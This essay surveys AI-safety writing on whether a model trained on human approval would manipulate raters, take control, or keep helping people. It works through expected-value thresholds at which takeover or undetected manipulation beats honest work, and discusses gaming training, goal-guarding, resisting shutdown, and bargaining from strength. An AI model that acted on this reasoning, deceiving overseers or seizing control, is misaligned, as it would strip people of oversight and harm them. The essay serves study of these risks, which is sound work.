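# Would an AI that values human approval manipulate people, remove them or stay helpful?

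## What training on human approval could lead a model to value

An approval-seeking AI values people's favourable judgement of it as an end in itself. The idea comes from how companies train AI models. People rate what a model does, and training adjusts the model so that its later behaviour earns higher ratings. After enough training, a model might come to value the ratings themselves, or the good opinion behind them.

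While people can still correct or switch off a model that values their approval, its obvious course is to please them. It is much less clear what the model would do once they could no longer stop it. It might remove them, keep them and manufacture their approval, or continue to help them. Manufacturing approval means obtaining a favourable judgement by deceiving, coercing or altering people rather than by serving them well. Which of these the model would do depends on what exactly it values, because "approval" can mean several different things.

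Much of the debate starts from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, published in July 2022. Cotra argued that the most straightforward way to train a very powerful AI on human feedback would probably lead to a takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power from people against their will. Her argument depends on the details of the training.

### Training on human ratings

Cotra describes a training method that combines techniques already familiar in 2022. Developers first train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge of the world. They then train the model to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model works through many episodes.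 At each step of an episode, it receives an observation, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward.

Reward is a number that the training process assigns to the model's behaviour. A procedure called gradient descent then slightly changes the network's internal numbers so that whatever led to a higher reward becomes more likely next time. After very many such changes, the model is good at getting reward, at least in situations like those in training. This is true whatever the model wants, if it wants anything.

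For some tasks, a computer can calculate the reward. It can base the reward on the result of a chess game, for example, or partly on how fast a piece of software runs. It can't score a business plan or an answer about history this way, so developers rely on people's judgement. A rater reads the answer and gives it a high score if it seems truthful and helpful, or a low score if it seems false, overconfident or useless. The model's overseers are these raters and the staff who correct it and can shut it down.

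Training on human approval rewards a model according to how good raters judge its work to be. The work's actual quality affects the model only so far as it affects their judgment. Training therefore teaches the model to do good work when raters judge quality correctly, but when they misjudge it, training always adjusts the model toward what they rate highly.

What raters approve of differs in predictable ways from what is true or good for people. A rater who is wrong about a fact will score the true answer below the false one. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding the discovery than for reporting it. Flattery also raises scores, and raters tend to underrate harms that are delayed, unlikely but disastrous, or spread thinly across many people. A model can therefore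 earn higher scores by making a supply chain look efficient from day to day while leaving it less able to survive a rare crisis.

Raters can distort the reward even if they make no factual mistakes about the work they rate. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, the rules that turn behaviour into reward, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. A rater who wants reliable software and thinks long comments make it reliable will reward long comments. The model then learns to write long comments, whether or not they make the software more reliable.

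### Magma and Alex

Cotra tells the rest as a story about an imaginary company, Magma, which trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a desk. Her argument is conditional. She claims that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

- Racing forward: companies keep trying to build the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
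- Human feedback scales far: the same kind of training, with larger models and harder tasks, is enough to produce models that can advance science on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic precautions against takeover.

She thinks the assumption about scaling is plausible enough to be worth examining. She adopts the other two as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes them, and says the story is very unlikely to come true in its exact form. A company that takes serious precautions against takeover is therefore outside the case she is arguing about and does not refute her.

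In the laboratory phase, Alex works only on Magma's servers, and engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an earlier version. They look for bad behaviour, give low rewards for whatever they find, and repeat this until Alex passes every test they can devise. In the deployment phase, Magma runs hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of copies of Alex, connects them to the internet and puts them to work on research. People continue to train Alex with rewards. But the copies work many times faster than people, and their research speeds up further research, so the raters lose track of the detail. They judge by coarse signs instead, such as whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. As the raters understand less of the work, *j* can differ more from *q*.

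Cotra expects that, well before deployment, Alex will know that it is a model in training, what raters look for and which mistakes they tend to make. She compares it to a literature student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading. She argues that such a model will end up "playing the training game", which means doing whatever gets the most reward, even if that means knowingly going against its overseers' intent.

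Suppose that training consists of 1,000 episodes. In 990 of them, raters like the honest answer best, and it earns 1 point. In the other ten, a pleasing falsehood earns 1 point and the honest answer earns nothing. A model that is always honest earns 990 points, while a model that is honest except when a falsehood would score higher earns 1,000. Each of those ten episodes rewards dishonesty, and none of the 1,000 favours consistent honesty over selective honesty. Consistent honesty could at best tie, and only if the developers removed every episode in which the model could tell that deceiving people would score higher.

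Cotra considers the obvious fixes in the essay and its *Appendices*, and thinks each would change how Alex games its training but not stop it from doing so. More careful raters would catch more falsehoods, but Alex could always behave as if the most careful panel Magma can assemble were rating it. Magma could set traps by staging chances to cheat and penalising Alex for taking them, but Alex would then learn to estimate how likely a given chance is to be a trap. Magma could also demand that Alex justify its answers. That would help in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but much less in economics or policy, where the most persuasive argument is often not the correct one.

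How plausible this is depends on how much more reward a model would earn by playing the training game than by behaving honestly. Some researchers suspect that honesty is a simpler strategy for gradient descent to find than keeping one set of beliefs and presenting another. Cotra allows that this might be enough to favour honesty if the gap in reward were small, and ten points in a thousand, as in the figures above, might be small enough. She expects the real gap to be much larger because people's blind spots are large, but she has no measurement of it. She does not think playing the training game is a catastrophe in itself, since employees, students and politicians do something similar all the time, but she worries about what the same strategy would lead to in the deployment phase.

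### Three readings of "maximise reward"

A model that plays the training game behaves as though it wanted reward. Cotra points out that "reward" here could mean the recorded number, the score that a person enters, or what people believe.

Take the recorded number first. Write *r(e)* for the number that Magma's computers finally store for episode *e*. The AI maximises

Σ *r(e)*, summed over the episodes it cares about.

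This expression doesn't refer to people or require any to be alive. People matter to such an AI only because they can raise or lower the number. Strictly speaking, the AI seeks reward rather than approval, because a number it typed in itself would not record anyone's judgement.

The word "finally" matters because a reward can be changed after the episode ends. Suppose Magma discovers a deception months later and changes that episode's reward to a large negative number. Cotra argues in the *Appendices* that this would teach Alex to aim for the figure that stands after all revisions. An AI with that aim has a reason to care who controls the records long after the episode ends, even if it cares only about one afternoon's work.

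Under the entered-score reading, the AI cares about people putting high scores into the computer. Write *s(p, e)* for the score that person *p* enters for episode *e*, and *P* for the set of people whose scores count. The AI maximises

Σ *s(p, e)*, summed over the people in *P* and the episodes it cares about.

A model that values the sum of the scores people enter needs at least one living person to enter them. That person need not be free, well informed or sincere, because a top score entered under threat adds as much to the sum as a sincere one. Cotra mentions variants in which the person writes praise or looks happy in front of a camera instead of entering a number.

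The belief reading drops the scores altogether. Write *b(p, t)* for how strongly person *p* believes, at time *t*, that the AI is doing a good job. The AI maximises

Σ *b(p, t)*, summed over the people in *P* and over time.

A belief needs a believer, so this too requires living people, or at any rate something that counts as a person with beliefs. It does not require the beliefs to be true. (An AI that valued informed approval, the approval people would give if they understood what it had done and nobody had manipulated them, would be maximising something else.)

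In the laboratory, the three quantities mostly rise and fall together because each causes the next. The rater believes that the work is good and enters a high score, which the computer stores. The quantities separate only in unusual episodes. If Alex used a fault in the rating website to turn a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up, the recorded number would go up while the rater's belief and click stayed the same. Cotra is unsure how often Alex would try something like this in the laboratory. If such episodes are rare, training gives a model little reason to value one quantity over the others, and its developers would have little evidence about which one it had come to value.

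Cotra thinks that under most readings of "reward", including all three of these, a powerful enough AI would do better by seizing control. Whether it would still need people afterwards depends on the reading.

### Whose approval, how it adds up, and for how long

The entered-score and belief readings share a general form:

*V* = Σ *γ*ᵗ · *F*(*a(p, t)* for every *p* in *P*), with *t* running from 0 (now) to *H*.

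Here *a(p, t)* is the approval that person *p* gives at time *t*, whether as a score or as a belief. *F* is a rule for combining many people's approval into one figure. *H* is the horizon, or how far into the future the AI cares about consequences. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later approval count for less. Cotra refers only to "some set" of people and doesn't specify the rest, but an AI's reasons for keeping particular people alive depend heavily on *P*, *F* and *H*.

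*P* might contain only particular individuals, such as the raters who scored the model during training. The AI would then place no value on anyone else's approval, so nobody could replace those raters. *P* might instead contain whoever currently works as a rater, in which case a new rater's approval would matter as much as a previous rater's did. Or it might contain everyone. Ratings from a small and changing staff are consistent with all three possibilities, so the training data may not determine which one the model learns.

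*F* might be a total or an average. Imagine ten people, of whom eight approve (1 point each) and two do not (0 points). The total is 8 and the average is 0.8. If the two critics disappear, the total stays at 8 but the average rises to 1, so an AI that wants a high average would gain from losing its critics. If instead ten lukewarm admirers join the original ten, each giving half a point, the average falls to 0.65 but the total rises to 13, so an AI that wants a high total would gain from having more admirers. Losing critics can also raise the total if disapproval counts as −1 instead of 0. The original total is then 6, and it rises to 8 when the two critics disappear.

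The horizon is where the recent literature has most to offer. In reinforcement learning the adjustment for an action depends on its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

*Gₜ* = *rₜ* + *γrₜ₊₁* + *γ²rₜ₊₂* + …

With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one per cent of its full value, compared with about 60 per cent when *γ* is 0.99. *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), written by Alex Mallen for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes an AI that wants reward on the whole current episode from one that chooses each action only for that action's own return. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard with language models, the two behave identically. They could still differ in how dangerous they are, because hardly any plan for taking over the world can be carried out in a single action.

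Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not coincide with one conversation. After finishing a task, a model may face a second episode in which it gets a separate reward for confessing what it did wrong in the first. An AI might also regard its whole deployment as one long episode, in which case a slow plan could succeed before the episode ended.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode*, a 2026 forum post, gives reasons for and against expecting a reward-seeking AI to care about anything beyond the current episode. The text that models learn from usually treats an AI as one individual with one name, and developers train it to have a consistent character, so a model may think of "its" reward as the reward of every copy. But training in which copies interact would penalise concern for other copies' reward. For example, a copy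 that kept quiet about a cheat to protect other copies would score badly on the confession task. Some AIs might keep this concern by hiding it until training ended, which researchers call goal-guarding.

The post's tentative credences for near-future reward-seeking models are 55 per cent for concern with the current episode only, 25 per cent for wider concern with goal-guarding, and 20 per cent for wider concern without it. These figures are based on argument, not measurement, and do not estimate how likely models are to become reward-seeking.

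### Whether training produces such a desire at all

Training on ratings may not give a model a desire for reward or approval, although everything so far supposes that it does. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens whatever inside the model produced the rewarded behaviour. If a tendency to seek correct solutions led a model to solve a puzzle, the reward would strengthen that tendency. A desire for reward would grow only if thoughts about reward were already helping to steer the model.

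Training that selects for high reward need not produce a model that wants high reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as an interest in solving puzzles. Similarly, natural selection favoured genes that spread, and it produced creatures who want companionship, money and prestige. Cotra makes the same comparison and finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with such indirect motives.

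*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, contrasts Turner's claim with the pseudonymous writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. They disagree partly about which algorithms matter. Turner was writing about methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, not programs that search for the action with the highest predicted reward.

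The objection faces a more specific difficulty with language models. Cotra notes in the *Appendices* that Alex would have read many papers on reinforcement learning during pretraining. It could have a good grasp of the concept of reward before it received any, and might adopt a policy of maximising reward almost at once. Thoughts about reward would then be present from the beginning for training to strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point about language models, though he still expects that ordinary training will not produce a model that chiefly wants reward. The point shows that a model could come to want reward, but not that this desire would outweigh the many others it might develop.

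Cotra mainly replies that her conclusion holds even if Alex lacks this desire. If Alex has a jumble of other motives, she compares Magma to someone trying to control a technologically advanced alien species with rewards and punishments. Whatever the aliens want, she argues, they would probably get more of it if people no longer had absolute control over them. She also considers the possibility that Alex really wants to help, but argues that a benevolent Alex would still have had to lie and flatter during training whenever that raised its ratings, just as an Alex with any other goal would. The ratings would therefore not have favored benevolence over other motives, and she thinks it brittle to bet that gradient descent happens to produce it anyway.

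This reply is less well supported than the argument about ratings. It relies on a general claim about capable agents, that most motives favour taking control, and several researchers have tried to prove versions of that claim as theorems. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such theorems and to their use as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. Cotra argues informally and does not rely on the theorems, so his criticism does not refute her reply, but it does mean that the theorems cannot be used to support it. A motive that is weak, local or quickly satisfied may give an AI little reason to take control.

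Even if the reply succeeds, and the motives that training selects matter less for whether a takeover happens, they still matter a great deal for what happens to people. An AI that took control to pursue an unrelated goal would have no use for anyone's approval afterwards, so it would not have that reason to keep people alive. Only an AI that values approval, or something close to it, would face the choice between removing people and manufacturing their approval.

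In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen asks which patterns of thought would cause actions in training that make those patterns most likely to survive into deployment. He describes three families. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want long-term power for some other purpose and pursue reward as a step towards it. Kludges are bundles of separate habits that happen to score well, such as telling users what they want to hear or writing the expected test answers straight into a program.

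At their most successful, all three behave the same way during training but differently in deployment. A model that flatters users because it wants a high score has a reason to look for better ways of getting one. A model that flatters users only out of habit isn't pursuing approval, and Mallen thinks it is unlikely to carry out unprecedented strategies competently. Developers can't tell which of these models they have by observing flattery.

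One reason Mallen gives for taking fitness-seekers seriously is that their single goal applies in every situation, which may make it easy for training to reinforce. Schemers also have a single goal, but they must keep in mind that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves their long-term plan. Training never uses that condition, so the model might lose it. This is a conjecture about how neural networks learn, and Mallen does not claim that fitness-seekers are certain to arise. He does argue that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also find similar motivations plausible, such as wanting to remain in use even if that means giving up reward.

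That neighbouring motive sits further along the same causal chain as Cotra's three readings. The rater's belief leads to an entered score, the score is recorded as a number, the number is used to adjust the model, and the adjustment affects the model's influence in deployment. The reasoning that makes it plausible for a model to want the number also gives some support to the idea that it would want the links on either side. Wanting people's good opinion is one of several possible motives. Mallen comes closest to it when he lists "apparent-success seeking" among the motives that could explain the cheating researchers observe in current models. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), a later post from Mallen's organisation, Redwood Research, judges that current models' misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though it is still somewhat incoherent.

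*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, offers a rival account that begins from pretraining. It proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many different characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is in effect the character people talk to. On this account, a natural guess is that an AI would care about approval in roughly the way the character does. A conscientious assistant likes people to think well of its work, but it also cares about the work and about the people, which is very different from maximising Σ *s(p, e)*. The crucial question is then how much heavy reinforcement learning changes the character, because the pressures Mallen describes operate at that stage.

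Mallen thinks his model omits what may be the dominant influence on AI motives. AIs may reflect on what they want. Once they have better memory and can communicate more easily with one another, ideas may also spread among them much as culture spreads among people. He therefore expects motives to keep changing during deployment. A model that finished training wanting high scores from its raters might come to care about what people in general believe, or only about the recorded number, and tests at the end of training would not reveal which.

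## When taking control would pay better than pleasing people

An AI that values approval and can plan ahead has three broad ways to get it. It can serve people honestly and accept whatever approval that earns, stay under human oversight while quietly manipulating the people who judge it, or take over and then arrange its own approval. If the AI chooses by expected value, it multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by that result's probability, adds these up, and picks the option with the highest total.

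### Why overseers can't always give full marks

Cotra argues that an AI like Alex could get more reward by taking over than by pleasing its overseers, because with permanent control of its own reward it could have the maximum every time. Overseers can't give it that and still train it. If Alex wrote four answers to a question and the raters gave them all the top score, training would have no better answer to reinforce, and Alex would learn nothing. To improve Alex, the raters have to hold some reward back for work better than they are getting now. They also make mistakes, and will sometimes mark down an answer that deserved full marks.

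This shows that control of the reward always offers some gain, but not that the gain is large. It also applies only while developers are still using the reward to train the model, and it fits some readings of approval better than others. Raters can believe that Alex does superb work and still mark it strictly so that it keeps improving, so strict marking doesn't limit an AI that cares about their beliefs. Such an AI falls short of the maximum only because its work sometimes disappoints people, fairly or unfairly.

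### The odds at which takeover pays

Set the payoff of a successful takeover at 1. Let *c* be the payoff of cooperating, *f* the payoff of trying to take over and failing, and *w* the AI's estimate of its chance of winning. The attempt is then worth

*w* · 1 + (1 − *w*) · *f*.

This is more than *c* when

*w* > (*c* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

Suppose honest work gets 80 per cent of the maximum reward, so *c* = 0.8, and overseers respond to a failed takeover attempt by shutting the AI down permanently, so *f* = 0. An attempt then has a higher expected reward than honest work once the AI thinks it is more than 80 per cent likely to succeed. These numbers and those in the variations that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities in a real model. Cotra describes the same threshold without figures, saying that as the copies of Alex become more capable relative to people,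 their odds improve until an attempt has a higher expected reward than continuing to do what people want.

Under oversight, though, the AI may earn more reward by manipulating people than by serving them honestly. Suppose manipulation earns a reward of 1 when it works, overseers detect it 5 per cent of the time, and the AI gets nothing for an episode in which it is caught. The expected reward is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. That is more than honest service earns, and more than takeover earns unless takeover is at least 95 per cent likely to succeed. Over a wide range of takeover odds, people would therefore keep control of such an AI, but it would regularly deceive them.

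Catching more manipulation makes the AI more honest, but it also makes staying under oversight less attractive compared with takeover. If overseers detect manipulation 15 per cent of the time, its payoff falls to 0.85, and takeover becomes worthwhile at an 85 per cent chance of success instead of 95. Once they detect more than 20 per cent, honesty has a higher payoff than manipulation, and the threshold stays at 80. In practice, better detection would probably make a takeover harder too, since people who spot forged records are more likely to spot preparations for a takeover.

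The penalty for manipulation matters as well as the detection rate. If an AI discounts each successive episode by a further 1 per cent, and the first detection ends its deployment, constant manipulation is worth about 16 episodes of full marks to it, while honest service is worth 80. In Cotra's story, Magma instead gives the manipulation a bad score and keeps using Alex, because withdrawing it could be extremely costly when competitors are about to deploy something similar.

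Punishing failed takeovers raises the threshold for attempting one, but never to 100 per cent. If a failed attempt leads only to some retraining, after which the AI still expects half the maximum reward, then *f* = 0.5 and takeover has the higher expected reward once its chance of success passes 60 per cent. If failure brings a heavy negative reward, so that *f* = −1, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and at *f* = −9 it is 98 per cent. These penalties don't reduce the reward for a successful takeover, because overseers who have lost control can't enter a bad score. Cotra therefore expects that punishing Alex for premature attempts would mostly teach it to avoid anything people could punish later and to wait for a chance to act before they understood what it was planning.

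An AI might also wait after its odds have passed the threshold, which is the lowest odds at which an attempt beats permanent cooperation. Suppose it cares about the next ten years, has an 85 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 97 per cent chance in a year. Attempting takeover now is worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, while cooperating for a year and then attempting it is worth 0.8 + 0.97 × 9 = 9.53. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would have no reason to wait.

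### What else has to be true

The formula assumes that the AI considers takeover. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, sets out what else has to hold before an attempt would be rational. The AI must be able to make plans, its behaviour must come from planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Its search must include plans for taking over, whereas a person sent out for coffee normally considers only ordinary ways of getting it. The AI must also care about some result in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then help bring that result about.

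An AI that meets these conditions would try to take control only if it preferred its best takeover plan to its best harmless one. Carlsmith lists five factors in that choice, and four of them match terms in the formula. The AI's satisfaction without takeover is *c*, its dislike of failure determines *f*, its chance of success is *w*, and its ambition is how much it values the world it would control afterwards. The fifth factor is inhibition, which is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to take control, such as lying to people or killing them.

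If the AI's inhibitions reduce the value of winning by *k*, the threshold becomes (*c* − *f*)/(1 − *k* − *f*). With *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0, a *k* of 0.1 raises the threshold from 80 to about 89 per cent. If *k* is 0.2 or more, the AI has nothing to gain from trying to take control, however good its odds. But an AI with many routes to power might find one that its inhibitions don't cover. For example, a rule against killing people does little good if the AI can build another machine to do it and doesn't count that as killing.

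How ambitious the AI is depends on how it adds up approval. An AI that wants a high average score on a fixed scale may already get most of what it wants. One that wants the largest possible total, from as many approvers as possible for as long as possible, might see what it could get under human control as only a hundredth of what was available. Then *c* is 0.01. If failure means losing only what it would have had under oversight, a 1 per cent chance of success would be enough to make trying to take control worthwhile, even at *f* = 0.

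Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting an AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could win easily and in many ways. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to keep checking that it has done so. This AI is already almost certain of getting all it wants, so it would gain very little from a takeover. The plan would look much less appealing if it carried even a 1 per cent chance of people shutting the AI down and destroying its one paperclip.

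One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the best harmless alternative to taking control would be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. That may be right for an AI with an alien goal, but the objection is weaker for an AI that values approval, because people give approval to good assistants every day. Approval-seeking AIs therefore look less dangerous than many other misaligned AIs when they are unlikely to succeed in taking control. This advantage disappears when success is nearly certain, because any *c* below 1 is then too low to deter them.

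### Horizon, patience and risk

Suppose a takeover would take 30 days, during which the AI would get no approval, and afterwards it would get 1 unit a day instead of 0.8. An AI that cares about the next *H* days gets 0.8*H* by cooperating and *H* − 30 from a takeover that succeeds. The two are equal at 150 days, so an AI with a shorter horizon would turn down even a takeover certain to work. If we assume again that failure leaves the AI with nothing, a takeover would need about an 89 per cent chance of success to match cooperating over 300 days, and about 81 per cent over 3,000 days.

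A short horizon gives less protection if the AI can prepare for a takeover in secret while still collecting its ratings. The AI then loses no reward during the 30 days of preparation, so a takeover that is certain to succeed brings it more reward than pleasing people if its horizon is longer than 30 days. A short horizon gives no protection if the AI treats its whole deployment as a single episode or comes to care about the reward of later copies.

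Risk aversion usually raises the threshold. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Suppose an AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of the approval it gets. Four-fifths of the maximum approval then gives it about 89 per cent of the maximum satisfaction, so takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above about 89 per cent, rather than 80. But this effect depends on cooperation being safe. If the AI expected an 80 per cent chance of full approval and a 20 per cent chance that its developers would scrap it, cooperation would be a gamble too. Takeover would then be the better choice at any chance of success above 80 per cent, however strongly the AI disliked risk.

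*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, January 2026) presents a formal model centred on the risk of shutdown. An AI receives a reward *r* at every time step while it is running. As long as people remain in control, they have a fixed chance *d* of permanently shutting it down at each step. The AI can "confront" them at any time, and confrontation always succeeds. Confronting them forfeits that step's reward and subtracts a further one-off amount *C*, but the AI then receives *r* at every later step with no risk of shutdown. The AI discounts future rewards by a factor *γ*, which is close to 1 for a patient AI.

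Cooperating for ever is worth *r*/(1 − *γ*(1 − *d*)), and confronting at once is worth *γr*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. Saklakov's main result is that the AI does better by confronting when

*C* < *r* · [*γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *d*))].

With *γ* = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, the AI would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to take control. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance, it would give up only about 3.7. A very impatient AI, with *γ* = 0.5, wouldn't confront people even if it faced a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at every step and would lose only the current step's reward, because it values later rewards too little to make up for that loss. When the current step's reward is all the AI would lose, it would confront people if *γ* > 1/(1 + √*d*), which is about 0.91 when the chance of shutdown, *d*, is 1 per cent.

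In this model the AI earns the same reward per step before and after takeover. Its only gain is safety from shutdown, so Cotra's ceiling would add a further reason to take control. The assumption that confrontation always succeeds works strongly the other way. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, and that *C* is zero. The odds it needs are then the value of cooperating divided by the value of a successful confrontation:

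| Discount factor *γ* | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating (in units of *r*) | Value of successful takeover | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 9 | never worth it |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 9.2 | 99 | 9% |

An AI that is more patient, or at greater risk of being shut down, is willing to try taking control at much worse odds. The risk of shutdown in this model doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, and that matters a lot. Shutting AIs down at random or out of general suspicion makes good behaviour less attractive and gives a patient AI more reason to rebel, whereas a credible threat to shut an AI down *if* it misbehaves discourages misbehaviour.

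Saklakov extends the model to a game in which people choose whether to trust the AI or strike first. He argues that no peaceful outcome is stable if the AI would gain by confronting people and both sides know it. In that case, people should shut the AI down before it acts, and the AI has even less reason to cooperate because it expects this. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace can last. He also rules out a stable peace with an AI that would neither gain nor lose by fighting, which seems too strong. Such an AI loses nothing by cooperating, and people do best to trust an AI that cooperates, so peace is still an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

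Saklakov's broader claim that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to confront people is less secure. It draws on theorems about power-seeking, and Thorstad criticises how those theorems are used. By Saklakov's own thresholds, an AI may also lack that incentive if it is impatient or if the downsides of a takeover are too large.

### Paying the AI to cooperate

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Mallen proposes that developers try to make cooperation more attractive by satisfying an AI's wants that are easy to satisfy, for as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. Mallen compares this to feeding people. Hunger isn't a noble motive, but good people have it too, and almost anyone will lie or steal if that is the only way to eat.

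He illustrates this by retelling Cotra's story, in which, he argues, the developers' own responses drive Alex towards takeover. Alex hides flaws in its work to get more reward, the developers catch and punish some of this, and Alex comes out of the next round of training better at hiding. This repeats until the developers no longer observe any misbehaviour and Alex is confident enough to seize control.

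In Mallen's version, the developers ask Alex what it wants and promise to provide it if that takes few resources. They test its answer by giving it real choices. Suppose they find that Alex wants them to calculate an update to its network using a reward of 1, but doesn't care whether they ever deploy the updated network. Suppose also that it wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 0. After each task, the developers calculate the update with a reward of 1 and set the result aside. They add a small bonus for good work. Mallen admits that this desire is implausibly specific and uses it only to keep the example simple.

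Satiation avoids the ceiling by using the separate copy. Giving full marks every time would ruin the training of the model that people use, but these marks are never used to train it.

A satiated AI has little to gain from takeover. Mallen argues that if all of an AI's unintended desires take few resources to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds the satisfaction developers offer, as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by its confidence that they will deliver it. If they promise 0.99 of the maximum and the AI is 90 per cent confident in them, the threshold is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. At 50 per cent confidence, it is just under 0.5. Once the offer is close to the maximum, developers can raise the threshold much further only by increasing the AI's trust in them.

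To find the right payment, Mallen suggests giving the AI a choice during ordinary work. It can take a guaranteed payment or a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral result otherwise. Developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two. They have to honour every offer, including those made during the experiment, or the AI will have good reason not to believe the next one. In an informal trial, Mallen offered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for doing a task well, or a 90 per cent chance of something cheap that it wanted more. It generally denied having such preferences. It reluctantly chose the donation in one of the two samples and declined to choose in the other. Two conversations are very little evidence, and an AI that did want high scores might deny it for fear of disapproval.

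The most serious limit on satiating an AI is that it may have hidden ambitions. Suppose 90 per cent of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 per cent is a desire for lasting power. Once the easy part is satisfied, the desire for power could drive most of what the AI does, although the AI would still risk losing what the developers give it if they caught it. Developers therefore need some confidence that an AI has no worse motives than the ones they can see before they satiate it, and this is harder to establish than the presence of the easily satisfied motives.

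The AI may also doubt that the developers will reward it. Developers have so much influence over an AI's beliefs that it could reasonably suspect they planted its memory of past rewards. It might trust them only while they depend on its work.

Rewards also can't restrain an AI that is very confident it could take control. Mallen finds it somewhat implausible that a vastly superintelligent AI would be content to stay under human control unless it were mostly aligned. A weaker AI might overestimate its chances. His lotteries wouldn't necessarily reveal this overconfidence, because an AI may treat the odds stated in an experiment differently from its uncertainty about its own abilities.

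Satiation could also make an AI lazier. An AI that keeps working after its code has failed the tests ten times because it hopes for a higher score may give up earlier if its score is guaranteed. Developers could train it to work harder, but the training might leave it dissatisfied with any reward that is easy to provide. Mallen therefore thinks satiation is most useful for AIs that can't yet take over but whose desire for high scores harms their work on tasks that people find hard to check, such as AI safety research. Once that desire is satisfied, an AI that also wants to help might do so more carefully.

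How easily a developer can satisfy an approval-seeking AI depends on the kind of approval it wants. A developer can enter a top score, or store one in a computer, with almost no effort. People can't simply decide to believe that bad work is good, so an AI that wants them to believe its work is good would be harder to satisfy unless it did good work or deceived them. Mallen doesn't count desires about distant places or the far future as easy to satisfy, because developers have too little control over what happens there. That would rule out an AI's desire for everyone to admire it for the next thousand years.

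### Bargaining instead of fighting

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that powerful AIs might prefer a deal to a war even if nobody satiates them. War is costly and risky, and it would give everyone whose plans it threatened a reason to resist, including other AIs. An AI could avoid war without obeying people forever. It could seek the right to own its labour, sell its services and lawfully buy what it wanted, such as an enormous number of paperclips. Barnett also doubts that AIs would unite against humanity, and thinks a future war would more likely have people and AIs on both sides.

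He accepts that AIs might be able to win easily, but says this wouldn't settle whether they would try. When takeover becomes easier, its advantage over a compromise may shrink, because a stronger AI can also get better terms peacefully. If lawful trade already gave an AI 95 per cent of what it could have by conquest, a war that destroyed 6 per cent of the gains wouldn't be worth starting even if victory were certain. This is a real objection to any argument that assumes an AI would take over just because it could.

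A negotiated deal could still be bad for people. Neither side has a reason to accept less than it expects to get from fighting. Suppose that an AI is 98 per cent sure of defeating humanity, would get nothing if it failed, and would use up 1 per cent of the prize in the conflict either way. It would expect to get 97 per cent of the prize by fighting, so people could keep at most 3 per cent. As the AI's chance of winning approaches certainty, the most people can keep approaches the share that the conflict would use up. That share doesn't depend on what people need, and it may be worth less than the farmland that feeds them.

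A settlement must also survive later changes in power. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of winning expects 0.59 from a fight on the same assumptions, and might accept 0.7. If its chance rises to 98 per cent a year later, war becomes worth more to it than the old agreement. It could still have reasons to keep its word. AIs that own property might defend the rules protecting people's property, because seizing it would set a precedent that someone could use against them. But this protects people only if the AIs can't agree on an exception for human property.

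Another reply in the same discussion was that a takeover could be disastrous without being violent or illegal. AIs might legally persuade people to hand over everything, or build so many factories that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Barnett conceded that his argument didn't cover peaceful takeovers in which people gradually and voluntarily give AIs control. However, he counted the factory case as violent and unlawful.

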